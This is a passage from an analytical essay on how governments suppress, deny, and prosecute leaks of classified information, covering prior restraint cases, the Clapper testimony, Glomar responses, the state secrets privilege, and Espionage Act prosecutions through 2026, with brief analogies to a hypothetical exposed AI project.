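The statute is part of the explanation, but Warren also relied on the kind of information involved. The Pentagon Papers described decisions that officials had made three to twenty-odd years earlier. A foreign government could learn from them how Washington had behaved, but it could not use them to build anything. A design that the United States first tested successfully in 1952 still works decades later, so its age does not make it harmless. If an AI project were exposed, a memo about ignored safety warnings would resemble the Pentagon Papers, while a method for training a dangerous model would be closer to Morland's article.

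Even so, it is doubtful that the article met Stewart's test. Any damage would have come years after publication, and only if some country also had the materials, factories and expertise to use Morland's outline. Warren seems to have decided that a small chance of an enormous catastrophe justified the order, rather than requiring certainty. That reasoning is attractive when the feared harm is nuclear war, but it lets the government win with weak evidence if the disaster it describes is bad enough. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help, though it would be hard to find out if one had.

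### Former officials have fewer rights

The government has had far more success against its own former employees, because they sign contracts. In 1977 Frank Snepp, who had been a CIA analyst in Saigon at the end of the Vietnam War, published *Decent Interval*, a critical account of the American evacuation. He had promised to show the agency anything he wrote about it before publication, but he didn't submit the book. When the government sued him, it conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

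In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, without hearing oral argument, that Snepp had broken a duty of trust and had to give the government everything he earned from his book. A lower court had also ordered him to submit future manuscripts for review. The three dissenters thought this amounted to a prior restraint on a citizen's right to criticise his government. The majority dealt with the First Amendment largely in a footnote. In 2020 the government used the same rule to win a judgment of more than $5 million against Edward Snowden over his memoir and paid speeches.

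A court can take an author's money more easily than it can stop a book. In June 2020 the Trump administration asked for an emergency order to block a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser who had not waited for final clearance. Judge Royce Lamberth thought that Bolton had probably broken his agreements and exposed the country to harm. But he refused the order because the publisher had already shipped more than 200,000 copies and many newsrooms had the book, so blocking it would achieve nothing.

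### Spycatcher

British judges took longer to accept that an order had become pointless. Peter Wright, a retired officer of MI5, the domestic security service, had moved to Tasmania and written a memoir called *Spycatcher*. He alleged that a former head of MI5 had been a Soviet agent and that some officers had plotted against Prime Minister Harold Wilson. Wright was beyond the reach of the British police, so the British government sued in Australia in 1985 to stop the book. When *The Observer* and *The Guardian* reported some of the allegations in June 1986, the government obtained injunctions against both papers in London.

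To get a temporary injunction, the government needed only an arguable case that Wright had broken a duty of confidence, and a judge who thought that waiting for a trial would do less harm than publishing. This was a much easier standard to meet than Stewart's test. The orders also reached further than American ones. Courts held that a newspaper not named in an injunction could be in contempt if it knowingly defeated the order's purpose.

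The book went on sale in the United States in July 1987 and became a bestseller. Travellers brought copies home, and the British government did not try to stop them at customs. On 30 July the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still voted three to two to keep the injunctions in force, so British newspapers could not report the contents of a book their readers could order by post. The Australian courts ruled against the government, and in October 1988 the Lords refused a permanent ban because nothing remained secret. They did make *The Sunday Times* hand over its profits from an extract.

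In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights found that the injunctions were justified at first but violated freedom of expression from the end of July 1987, once the book had been published in the United States. Since 2000, the Human Rights Act has generally required a British judge to find that the government is likely to win at trial before halting publication. This test is stricter than the old one, but still much easier for a government to meet than the American test.

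### When copies are in several countries

Even a strict injunction binds only people the court can punish. In February 2008 the Swiss bank Julius Baer persuaded a federal judge in San Francisco to order WikiLeaks' main web address disabled. The site stayed available at other addresses, which supporters circulated. Two weeks later the judge withdrew the order, observing that it had mainly drawn attention to the documents.

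An injunction can still delay publication, and some secrets need only a short delay. A troopship's sailing date, for example, needs no protection after the ship has arrived. An injunction held up *The Progressive*'s article for six months, and the *Spycatcher* orders restrained British newspapers for more than two years. An order can also keep a story out of large newspapers and bookshops, which have property to lose, even when determined readers can find it elsewhere. But if a secret stays dangerous for decades, delay does little good unless officials reach every copy first.

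In the summer of 2013 British officials told Alan Rusbridger, the editor of *The Guardian*, that they would go to court if he did not return or destroy the paper's copy of Snowden's files. They said foreign spies might steal the files from a newsroom. Rusbridger told them there were other copies abroad. He feared an injunction would freeze all reporting from London, and he would not hand over material that might help to identify a source. On 20 July three of his staff destroyed the computers in the basement with angle grinders and drills while two technicians from GCHQ, Britain's eavesdropping agency, watched and took notes. *The Guardian* moved its editing of the stories to New York, where the American government had not asked any court to stop them.

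## What do officials say once the secret is out?

After a secret appears in print, officials can deny the story, refuse to discuss it, dispute what it means or release documents of their own. Foreign governments and judges also hear the answer, so one that calms voters may cause trouble in court. Later documents have contradicted several American denials and reassurances. Refusals to comment have held up much better because they make no claims that could be proved false.

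### Denials

The best-known false denial of the Snowden affair came three months before the leak that exposed it. At an open Senate hearing on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." When Wyden asked again, he added, "Not wittingly." Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew about the phone-records program. *James Clapper’s testimony one year later* (Contorno, 2014) reports that Wyden had sent Clapper the question beforehand and asked his staff after the hearing to correct the record. They would not do so publicly.

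After the first Snowden stories appeared on 5 and 6 June, Clapper gave three different explanations of his testimony to Congress. On 6 June he said he had meant that the NSA did not "voyeuristically pore through" Americans' emails, though nobody had mentioned email in the exchange. Two days later he told NBC that he had chosen the "least most untruthful" answer to an unfair question. In a letter dated 21 June, which his office released on 2 July, he apologised for a "clearly erroneous" answer (Roll Call, *Clapper Apologizes for Erroneous Testimony to Congress*, 2013). He wrote that he had been thinking of a program aimed at foreigners and "simply didn't think of Section 215" (quoted in Kelly, *James Clapper Says He Forgot About the Patriot Act*).

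The NBC interview and the letter are hard to reconcile, because someone can't pick the least untruthful answer about a program he has forgotten.

Clapper cannot have fooled the committee, whose members already knew about the program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee* argues that the senators share the blame for misleading the public, because they could have announced, without revealing any secret, that the hearing record contained errors. Robert Turner, a national-security lawyer at the University of Virginia, told Contorno that Wyden was at fault for forcing Clapper to choose between lying and disclosing a secret. Wyden replied that Clapper had declined to answer other questions that day. Turner responded that if Clapper had declined this one, everyone watching would have known the true answer was yes.

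Senator Rand Paul called for Clapper's prosecution, and seven House Republicans asked the attorney general to investigate. The Justice Department never charged him, and the five-year limit for a false-statement case ran out in March 2018. President Obama said Clapper should have been more careful but kept him in office until the administration ended. The testimony damaged Clapper's reputation. Snowden later called it his breaking point, but it can't have started his plan to leak, because he had first contacted journalists months earlier.

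In 2025 the White House denied a leaked intelligence judgement about Iran rather than the existence of a secret program. On 21 June President Trump announced that American bombers had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. Three days later CNN reported that a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, put the setback to Iran's nuclear program at only months. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, called the assessment "flat-out wrong", but confirmed it was real by complaining in the same statement that someone had leaked a Top Secret document. Officials also pointed out, correctly, that the assessment was made with low confidence. The next day the CIA's director said newer intelligence showed that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities.

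Later reporting did not fully support either version. In early July the Pentagon's spokesman estimated a setback of one to two years. NBC News then reported a newer assessment that the strikes had largely destroyed one of the three sites and damaged the other two less badly. International inspectors could not verify what had happened to roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so any estimate of the setback depended partly on whether Iran could still reach it. The leaked estimate may have been too low, but no one knew enough to justify the word "obliterated." In August the defense secretary dismissed the head of the agency that had written the leaked assessment. The Pentagon gave no detailed explanation.

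### Neither confirming nor denying

Turner was right that a refusal can give away the answer, so agencies give the same refusal whether or not the secret exists. This is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, the CIA's submarine-salvage ship. In 1975 Harriet Phillippi, a journalist at *Rolling Stone*, asked the CIA for records of its attempts to keep the ship's story out of the press. She used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. The CIA answered that it could neither confirm nor deny having such records, because confirming they existed would connect it to the ship. Newspapers had already reported that connection, but the Office of Government Information Services (2024), part of the National Archives, explains that confirming the records would have officially acknowledged it, which a leak did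 not do.

In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the CIA, though some later summaries, such as the ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA* (2023), cite the case as a victory for the agency. Phillippi objected that the trial judge had relied on two sealed statements she could not read, but she did not argue that such refusals were always unlawful. The appeals court held that the CIA must first justify its refusal publicly, in as much detail as possible, and let her challenge the explanation. Only then could the judge turn to secret evidence, if it was still necessary.

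In May 1977 the new Carter administration dropped the earlier refusal and admitted that the CIA was responsible for the project. It identified 154 records, releasing 16 in full and 134 with deletions. Phillippi sued for the rest and lost. In *Phillippi v. C.I.A.* (1981), the D.C. Circuit noted that the public had heard two plausible explanations of the ship, first seabed mining and then the submarine. The partial disclosure did not oblige the agency to say which was true.

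An agency loses the right to keep quiet about information that has been officially acknowledged. The D.C. Circuit listed three conditions for official acknowledgement in *Fitzgibbon v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1990). The requested information must be as specific as the information already public, must match it, and must have been made public through an official, documented disclosure.

Judges apply these conditions strictly. When the historian Alan Fitzgibbon was studying the 1956 disappearance of a Dominican dictator's critic, a court let the CIA withhold a station's location in records from that year. Congress had revealed a CIA presence in the Dominican Republic, but only for 1960 and 1961. In 2024 the same court held that a Senate report could not acknowledge anything on the CIA's behalf, even though the agency had commented on the report and helped to declassify it, according to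 the Justice Department's *Connell v. CIA* (2024).

An agency can lose the right to refuse to say whether it has records on a subject if officials discuss that subject publicly. President Obama and two senior officials had already spoken publicly about drone strikes when the CIA refused to say whether it had records about them. In 2013 Judge Merrick Garland declined to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Federal court rejects CIA’s denial of drone strikes as ‘fiction’* (2013). The Justice Department's *ACLU v. CIA* (2013) explains that the ruling was narrow. The CIA could no longer hide that it had an interest in drone strikes, but it did not have to say whether it flew the drones. The court also left open whether the agency could refuse to say how many records it had or to describe them.

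### How a reported fact can stay secret in court

A Glomar response answers a request for records, while the state secrets privilege can keep evidence out of a lawsuit. The privilege's modern form comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and formally claim that disclosure would harm national security. A judge then decides whether the claim is justified, and examines it more closely if the other side badly needs the evidence. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the privilege applies no matter how much the other side needs the evidence.

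In *Reynolds*, the widows of three civilians requested an Air Force report on a bomber crash as evidence. The report eventually became public, and relatives who read it found evidence of negligence and, in their view, no military secrets. An appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005.

*United States v. Zubaydah* (2022) shows how far the state secrets privilege now reaches. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, says the CIA held and tortured him in Poland in 2002 and 2003. He sought testimony from James Mitchell and John Jessen, the contractors who designed the CIA's interrogation program, for a Polish criminal investigation. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the site was in Poland. Mitchell had written a memoir about the program, and both men had testified about it elsewhere, using code names for the locations. The CIA had never named a host country.

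The Supreme Court ruled that the state secrets privilege can cover information that is already public, reversing a lower court. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that foreign intelligence services cooperate with the CIA because they trust it to keep the relationship secret, so confirmation by an insider could do damage that press reports had not. Mitchell and Jessen had worked directly for the CIA and played a central part in its interrogation program, so the Court treated confirmation by them as equivalent to confirmation by the agency. If engineers at a private company built a secret AI system for the government, officials could use the same reasoning to keep them from testifying.

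Zubaydah's lawyers said at the hearing that they cared less about the country than about what had happened to him there. This weakened their case for learning the location, and the Court dismissed the whole request because any answer about the site would tend to confirm where it was. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that the location was privileged but dissented from the dismissal. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, saw no evidence that acknowledging "what the world already knows to be true" would cause further harm, as Courthouse News reported, and suspected that the government mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment. The CIA still did not have to confirm the name of a host country, more than sixteen years after *The Washington Post* had agreed to leave those names out.

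### Plots stopped and people harmed

Officials who cannot deny that a program exists often argue that it saved lives or that the leak will lead to deaths. In June 2013 Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told Congress that the surveillance programs Snowden had revealed had helped prevent more than 50 "potential terrorist events". The agency soon put the number at 54. The figure combined the bulk collection of Americans' phone records with the collection of foreigners' communications under Section 702, but officials used it to defend each program.

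Under questioning by Senator Patrick Leahy in October, Alexander agreed that not all 54 cases were plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States. The phone records had been decisive in one case, perhaps two. That December the President's Review Group, five experts Obama had appointed, found that the phone-records program was "not essential to preventing attacks" and that investigators could have obtained the same information in time with ordinary court orders.

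The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reached a similar conclusion in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the investigation. Over seven years, the records had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack. In 2020 an appeals court upheld his conviction, but wrote that officials' public statements about the program's role in his case were inconsistent with the classified file, which it had read.

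Two of the board's five members objected that a program can be useful without having stopped a plot, for example by letting investigators quickly rule out a domestic connection. The board was much more positive about Section 702, which it credited in a later report with helping to uncover plots. Alexander therefore had some real successes to describe, but most came from Section 702, while the sharpest criticism in Congress was of the phone records program.

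Claims that a leak has killed people are even harder to check. In July 2010, days after WikiLeaks published the Afghan war reports, Admiral Mike Mullen, the top US military officer, said the group might already have a soldier's or an Afghan family's blood on its hands. Three years later, at Chelsea Manning's sentencing, prosecutors called Robert Carr, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage. His only example of a death was a man whom the Taliban claimed to have killed because of the leak. Under questioning, Carr conceded that the man's name was not in the files, and the judge disregarded his testimony about the killing.

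The files did name Afghans who had helped American forces, and American investigators might never have learned of a reprisal in a remote district. Officials also testified that some foreign contacts had become less willing to talk. But the government had still not identified any victims by June 2024, as the judge noted when she accepted a guilty plea from Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. The assessment by Robert Gates, the defense secretary in 2010, has held up better than Mullen's. Gates said that November that the leaked cables were embarrassing but that their consequences for foreign policy would be "fairly modest".

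No comparable testimony exists for Snowden, who has never stood trial. A Defense Intelligence Agency review called the scope of the compromised knowledge "staggering", but censors removed nearly all the supporting detail before its release in 2014. Michael Rogers, Alexander's successor, said that year that terrorist groups had changed how they communicated because of the leaks, though he avoided calling the damage catastrophic. It is quite plausible that some groups adapted, but the public record does not show how much intelligence the NSA lost as a result.

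### Releasing some of the documents

In August 2013 the government itself began publishing documents about the surveillance programs. On August 21 Clapper's office opened a website, IC on the Record, and released several opinions of the FISA court. In one, from October 2011, Judge John Bates found that part of the collection under Section 702 violated the Constitution. The NSA had been picking up tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. Bates complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major program.

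A larger release in September showed that until 2009 the NSA had checked incoming phone records each day against a list of about 17,800 numbers, only about 1,900 of which met the standard the court had set. These documents supported the officials' argument that judges supervised the programs, but they also showed that the judges had received false information for years.

Officials presented the releases as a step towards openness, although EFF had already sued for some of the documents, including the 2011 opinion. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2025), on whose board Snowden has served, lists the publication of secret court opinions among the results of his leak. The leak and the lawsuits probably both contributed to the releases, since the suits had made slow progress before June 2013.

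The releases mostly covered programs that the court oversaw. They contained little about the NSA's collection abroad, most of which needs no court order, and gave no estimate of how many Americans' messages were collected under Section 702. Censors also blacked out the names of the phone companies, which affected a lawsuit over the phone-records program. In August 2015 an appeals court threw out an order against the program because the plaintiffs were customers of Verizon Wireless, and the government had acknowledged collecting records only from a different Verizon subsidiary, the one named in the order that Snowden had leaked.

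## Are leakers punished, and does punishment deter the next leak?

Investigators often fail to find the source of a leak. When they do find it, prosecutors may decide that a conviction isn't worth the secrets a trial would expose. The chance of prison after any given leak is therefore low, although the few leakers who are convicted can spend years there.

### What the Espionage Act forbids

The United States has no general law against disclosing classified information. Congress passed one in 2000, but President Clinton vetoed it. Prosecutors rely instead on the Espionage Act, mainly 18 U.S.C. 793(d) and (e).

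Subsection (d) applies to people who have the material lawfully, such as an analyst reading a report at work, while subsection (e) applies to people who have it without authority, such as the same analyst with a copy at home. Subsection (e) can also apply to someone who never had a clearance, including a reporter. Both subsections forbid passing the material on or keeping it. Keeping it is a crime for an authorised holder only if they refuse an official's demand to hand it over, but an unauthorised holder has to return it without being asked.

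The material must relate to the national defense. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941) the Supreme Court read "national defense" broadly, to cover "the military and naval establishments and the related activities of national preparedness". Lower courts have since required proof that the government held the information closely and that disclosure could do damage. A Top Secret marking is evidence of both, but a jury could in theory find the marking unwarranted and acquit.

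The defendant must also have acted "willfully", which courts generally take to mean knowing that the disclosure was unlawful. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant wanted to hurt the country. For "information", as opposed to documents, the Act also requires that the defendant had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. In 2006 a federal judge interpreted this requirement to mean that two pro-Israel lobbyists, accused of passing on what officials had told them, could be guilty only if they had acted in bad faith. The government dropped the case in 2009.

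Finally, the recipient must be someone "not entitled to receive" the material. Courts use the classification rules to decide who is entitled, so a reporter without a clearance does not qualify. The maximum sentence is ten years for each count, and prosecutors can charge each document separately.

The elements of the offence under the Espionage Act don't include the defendant's reasons for leaking. Samuel Morison, a Navy intelligence analyst who sent satellite photographs to a British defence magazine in 1984, argued that Congress had meant the Act for spies, not for people who talk to the press. A federal appeals court rejected this in 1988 because the Act applies to "whoever" discloses the material and makes no exception for newspapers. Judges have since tended to exclude evidence of good motives as irrelevant. A defendant can't easily plead necessity either, because that defence requires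 having had no lawful alternative, and prosecutors can point to the official channels for reporting concerns.

Judges doubt that a jury could weigh the public benefit of a disclosure against harm that may itself be secret. They are also reluctant to let each of several million clearance holders decide which secrets to keep. These worries are reasonable, but without a public-interest defence, someone who exposes a crime faces the same trial as someone who leaks out of vanity. Canada has allowed a narrow version of this defence since 2001, generally only for people who tried internal channels first. Britain's House of Lords refused to read one into the Official Secrets Act in 2002. In the United States, a defendant's motive usually comes up only at sentencing.

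### The trial of Ellsberg and Russo

Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo were the first people the government tried under the Espionage Act for giving secrets to newspapers. Russo had been Ellsberg's colleague at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon, and had helped him photocopy the Pentagon Papers. A grand jury in Los Angeles indicted Ellsberg on 28 June 1971, two days before the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers. By the end of the year prosecutors had expanded the indictment to fifteen counts of conspiracy, theft of government property and violations of the Act. Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison and Russo 35.

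The theft charges were rather strained. Ellsberg had copied the study and put the original back, so prosecutors had to argue that the government owned the information as well as the paper. When Ellsberg's lawyer asked him in court why he had copied the study, the prosecution objected and Judge William Matthew Byrne would not let him answer.

By then the White House had been running its own investigation for nearly two years. In July 1971 President Nixon's aides set up a small unit to stop leaks. Its members called themselves the "Plumbers". On 3 September two of them, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, directed a break-in at the Beverly Hills office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, Lewis Fielding. The team hoped to find material that would discredit Ellsberg in public, but found nothing useful.

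The Watergate investigation uncovered the burglary, and prosecutors told Byrne about it in late April 1973. Byrne then disclosed that John Ehrlichman, one of Nixon's closest aides, had met him twice during the trial to discuss his possible appointment as FBI director. The government then admitted that the FBI had overheard Ellsberg on a wiretap in 1969 and 1970, and that it could not find the records. On 11 May Byrne dismissed all the charges and barred a new trial, saying the events had "incurably infected the prosecution".

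Ellsberg went free without a jury verdict, so the case did not settle whether the Act covers leaks to the press. Ehrlichman and several others were later convicted over the break-in targeting Ellsberg, and some went to prison.

### The prosecutions that followed

No one else stood trial for leaking to the press until Morison in 1985. Most of the cases below date from after 2009.

| Defendant | Main charges | Outcome | Sentence |
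|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Morison, Navy analyst | Espionage Act; theft of government property | Convicted at trial, 1985; pardoned 2001 | 2 years |
| Thomas Drake, NSA executive | Five Espionage Act counts of retention; obstruction; false statements | Pleaded guilty to a computer misdemeanour, 2011 | 1 year's probation, 240 hours of community service |
| John Kiriakou, former CIA officer | Three Espionage Act counts; naming a covert officer; false statements | Pleaded guilty to naming the officer, 2012 | 30 months |
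| Chelsea Manning, Army analyst | 22 charges, including aiding the enemy | Court-martial convicted her on 20 and acquitted her of aiding the enemy, 2013 | 35 years; Obama commuted it after about 7 |
| Jeffrey Sterling, former CIA officer | Seven Espionage Act counts; three others | Convicted of nine counts, 2015 | 42 months |
| Reality Winner, NSA contractor | One Espionage Act count | Pleaded guilty, 2018 | 63 months |
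| Daniel Hale, former Air Force analyst and contractor | Four counts of obtaining or disclosing secrets; theft | Pleaded guilty to one Espionage Act count, 2021 | 45 months |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guardsman | Six Espionage Act counts | Pleaded guilty, 2024 | 15 years |
| Julian Assange, founder of WikiLeaks | 17 Espionage Act counts; computer intrusion | Pleaded guilty to one conspiracy count, 2024 | 62 months, already served in Britain |

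Prison sentences for leaking don't closely match the harm done. Winner sent *The Intercept* one report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems, and got a longer term than Hale, who supplied many documents about drone strikes. Sterling was convicted of leaking details of a botched operation against Iran that James Risen described in a book. Prosecutors relied mostly on records of calls and emails between the two men, usually without their contents, and never produced a witness who had seen Sterling hand over a secret.

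Drake had first complained about a wasteful NSA surveillance program through official channels, including the Pentagon's inspector general. He later gave a *Baltimore Sun* reporter information that he said was unclassified. The case collapsed shortly before trial, when prosecutors withdrew evidence rather than reveal what Judge Richard Bennett said the defence needed. Bennett called it "unconscionable" that the government had waited more than two years after searching Drake's house to charge him. Drake had lost his career and most of his savings by then, so the mild sentence understates his punishment.

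Senior officials have generally received lighter punishments. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, gave his biographer notebooks containing code words and the names of covert officers, and lied to the FBI about it. In 2015 he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received two years' probation and a $100,000 fine.

Assange's case worried journalists more than any other because he had published the files rather than leaked them from inside the government. Three of the counts against him were based solely on publishing the files. He pleaded guilty before an American appeals court could decide whether the First Amendment protected him, so Justice White's 1971 suggestion that the government might prosecute publishers remains untested.

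The table also gives a misleading picture of what happens when someone exposes a secret program. In the episodes that most resemble an exposed AI project, no known source has gone to prison for the disclosure. The government never charged anyone over the 1974 story about CIA domestic spying or the story about the secret prisons. The CIA did dismiss an officer, Mary McCarthy, for unauthorised contacts with reporters, but her lawyer denied that she had revealed the prisons. FBI agents searched Thomas Tamm's house in 2007 over the wiretapping story, and the Justice Department closed his case in 2011 without charges. Prosecutors charged Edward Snowden with theft and two violations of the Espionage Act in June 2013, but he was in Hong Kong and soon flew to Russia, where he has stayed.

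### Searching for sources through reporters

In 2013 the Justice Department revealed that it had secretly obtained two months of records for about 20 phone lines used by the Associated Press, while looking for the source of a story about a foiled bomb plot in Yemen. The records led investigators to Donald Sachtleben, a former FBI agent, who received 43 months for the leak. News organisations were furious, and the department tightened its rules on obtaining journalists' records.

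In July 2021 Attorney General Merrick Garland went much further. After learning that prosecutors had secretly sought the records of reporters at three news organisations, he barred the Justice Department from using subpoenas, warrants or court orders to obtain journalists' records of their newsgathering, with narrow exceptions. The ban became a formal regulation in 2022. Because the department had made the rule itself, Attorney General Pamela Bondi was able to withdraw it in April 2025. The new rule allows prosecutors to seek these records in leak cases, though they need senior approval and should first try other sources.

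Before dawn on 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter. They took a phone, two laptops, a recorder, a portable hard drive and a smartwatch, according to The Independent's *Pentagon contractor indicted in leak case*. Six days earlier the FBI had arrested Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems engineer for a government contractor, whom prosecutors accuse of being her source. The government has charged neither Natanson nor the *Post*.

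Natanson had written about gaining hundreds of new sources in the federal workforce. If agents had examined everything on her devices, they could have identified many people with no connection to Perez-Lugones, including some who had never handled a classified document. The *Post* asked for the devices back, and a magistrate judge in Alexandria temporarily barred the government from looking at them.

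In February the magistrate, William Porter, ruled that the court would review the material itself. The government had proposed that a "filter team" of its own employees, separate from the prosecutors, set aside anything unrelated to the case. Porter thought this gave the government too much access to a reporter's confidential sources. He also criticised prosecutors for not mentioning the Privacy Protection Act of 1980 when they applied for the warrant. That law generally forbids searches for a journalist's work materials unless the journalist is suspected of a crime. Possessing the materials usually doesn't count as that crime, but Congress made an exception for offences under the Espionage Act. So a prosecutor willing to treat a reporter as a suspect can get around much of the protection.

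### The cases of 2026

*Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter* (Cole, Polantz and Voytek, 2026) describes the indictment of Perez-Lugones later that January. The indictment has five counts of transmitting national defense information and one of retaining it, each with a maximum sentence of ten years. Prosecutors say that he sent Natanson photographs of classified documents through an encrypted app and that five of her articles used the information. They quote a message in which he told her he was going quiet "just to see if anyone starts asking questions". A prosecutor said in court that he had admitted mishandling secrets and was angry about "recent government activity".

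In April prosecutors in North Carolina charged Courtney Williams, an Army veteran, under the Espionage Act with leaking classified material to a journalist.

The FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a software developer for a CIA contractor, on 23 October. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) accuses him of giving secrets to a romantic partner who published them online. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) matches a fundraising post cited in the FBI's affidavit to *Capital & Empire*, journalist Aída Chávez's newsletter.

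The affidavit shows how little evidence investigators may need to identify a suspect. According to the FBI, at most six people opened the newsletter's page from the government facility between March and October. Brinksman was the only person investigators identified who had opened all five classified reports and all five matching articles. This evidence is circumstantial, and he has not been tried, but investigators used database logs to narrow the list of suspects without seizing the journalist's phone. The same comparison would be even easier in a secret AI project with only a few dozen people cleared for each compartment.

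On 5 October 2026, exactly ten years after the alleged leak, prosecutors filed two Espionage Act counts against James Comey, the former FBI director. They used a "criminal information", a statement of charges that no grand jury has approved, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026). The alleged leak concerns a 2016 *New York Times* article about a secret court order that required Yahoo to scan its customers' email. Prosecutors say Comey wanted to correct errors in a Reuters story from the day before and "directed staff to speak to" a *Times* reporter, according to The Pulse of NH's *Judge hears arguments over James Comey's request*.

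Comey denies wrongdoing. Two earlier investigations of the same article ended without charges, in 2018 and 2020. Prosecutors have ten years to bring a case under this part of the Espionage Act, and Goldsmith (2026) points out in *DOJ's Third Effort to Get Comey Is Another Loser* that the statute requires an "indictment" to be found within that time. The government filed a criminal information, which is not an indictment, so on a plain reading it was too late. The government argues that this filing gave it more time to get an indictment.

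KSL's *Judge puts off decision in Comey case as prosecutors pursue new indictment* describes a hearing on 30 October at which Judge Trevor McFadden declined to rule immediately, while prosecutors presented evidence to a grand jury. Prosecutors said some of the evidence concerned events as late as April 2017, which might keep part of the case alive. It seems there was still no ruling or indictment by early December. President Trump had publicly demanded that the department prosecute Comey and other opponents, and this was its third attempt in about a year, so the case is better evidence of that effort than of how the government usually treats leaks.

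John Bolton sent classified notes to relatives, not to the press, but his case resembles a leak prosecution because he too was a prominent critic of the president and his plea used the Espionage Act's language. He pleaded guilty in June to one of 18 counts. On 4 December Judge Theodore Chuang sentenced him to six months in prison, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for five years, stressing that a hacker linked to Iran had broken into an email account Bolton used. He also agreed to pay $2.25 million and give up his federal retirement pay. The Associated Press describes the offence as illegal retention, while The Highland County Press' *Former U.S. National Security Advisor John R. Bolton II sentenced* calls it "transmission and retention".

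### How often a leak leads to a charge

When an agency finds its secrets in the press, it can send the Justice Department a referral, a formal report that a crime may have occurred. The department has traditionally asked the agency eleven questions, including whether the published information is accurate, how many people had access to it, and whether the agency would declassify it for a trial. If hundreds of people had read the document, or the agency would not let a jury see it, there is little point in pursuing the case.

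Between 2005 and 2009, intelligence agencies sent the Justice Department 183 referrals about leaks, according to figures the FBI gave the Senate Judiciary Committee. The FBI opened 26 investigations, some on its own initiative, and identified 14 suspects. *The New York Times* reported in 2013 that Dennis Blair, who became director of national intelligence in 2009, asked for a similar count and learned that 153 referrals over four years had led to no indictments. Blair was dismayed and pressed for prosecutions to deter leaks.

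Prosecutors eventually charged at least five people over disclosures from those years: Drake, Kiriakou, Sterling, Stephen Kim (a State Department contractor) and Shamai Leibowitz (an FBI translator). Five people charged for 183 referrals is about one for every 37.

Referrals rose from an average of 39 a year under Obama to 120 in 2017 and 88 in 2018 under President Trump, then fell to 71 in 2019 and 55 in 2020. Attorney General Jeff Sessions told Congress in November 2017 that the department had 27 leak investigations open. No single official figure exists, but I count at least four people charged over classified material published in 2017 and 2018: Winner; Terry Albury, an FBI agent; Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer; and Henry Frese, a Pentagon analyst. That is 1.9 percent of the 208 referrals made in those two years.

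These estimates are rough because the government does not publish which referral led to which charge. They probably understate the risk to someone who leaks repeatedly. Prosecutors link Perez-Lugones and Brinksman to five articles each, and each article could have produced its own referral. But agencies don't refer every leak, so the chance that a single disclosure leads to a charge may be lower than 2 percent.

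### Why officials put up with leaks

One explanation for these numbers is that leakers are hard to identify. David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *The Leaky Leviathan* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2013) that this is only part of the explanation, and that the executive branch also tolerates leaks because its own leaders benefit from them.

Officials constantly give reporters secrets on purpose, to float a policy, claim credit, warn a foreign government or answer a critic. Pozen uses "plant" for a disclosure the leadership has approved, and "pleak" for the large middle ground in which a senior official speaks without clear permission but probably with the bosses' sympathy. Plants work partly because readers can't tell them from real leaks. If the government punished every real leak, everyone would know that an unpunished story was official, and the story would lose much of its credibility.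 Foreign governments might also feel obliged to respond to it. So officials have to leave a fair number of real leaks unpunished.

Pozen also thought leaks made a very secretive government easier for the public and Congress to accept, because some information about its conduct would usually get out. Agencies limited leaks by other means, such as excluding talkative officials from meetings.

Petraeus fared so much better than Winner because senior officials leak in ways that are useful to the government and have friends in it, while a junior contractor who mails a document to a website has neither advantage. This explanation fits less well with the rise in prosecutions after 2009, though Pozen argued that the increase was small compared with the number of leaks. Logs and email have also made sources much easier to find than they were when the government's enforcement habits formed.

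The Comey case would depart from the pattern Pozen described. If the allegation is true, the head of an agency had his staff correct an inaccurate story about a secret program, which is close to a textbook example of a pleak. Two sets of prosecutors reviewed the allegation and did not bring charges. A government that regularly charged such conduct would put its own officials at risk of prosecution after the next election.

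### Does the threat of prison keep people quiet?

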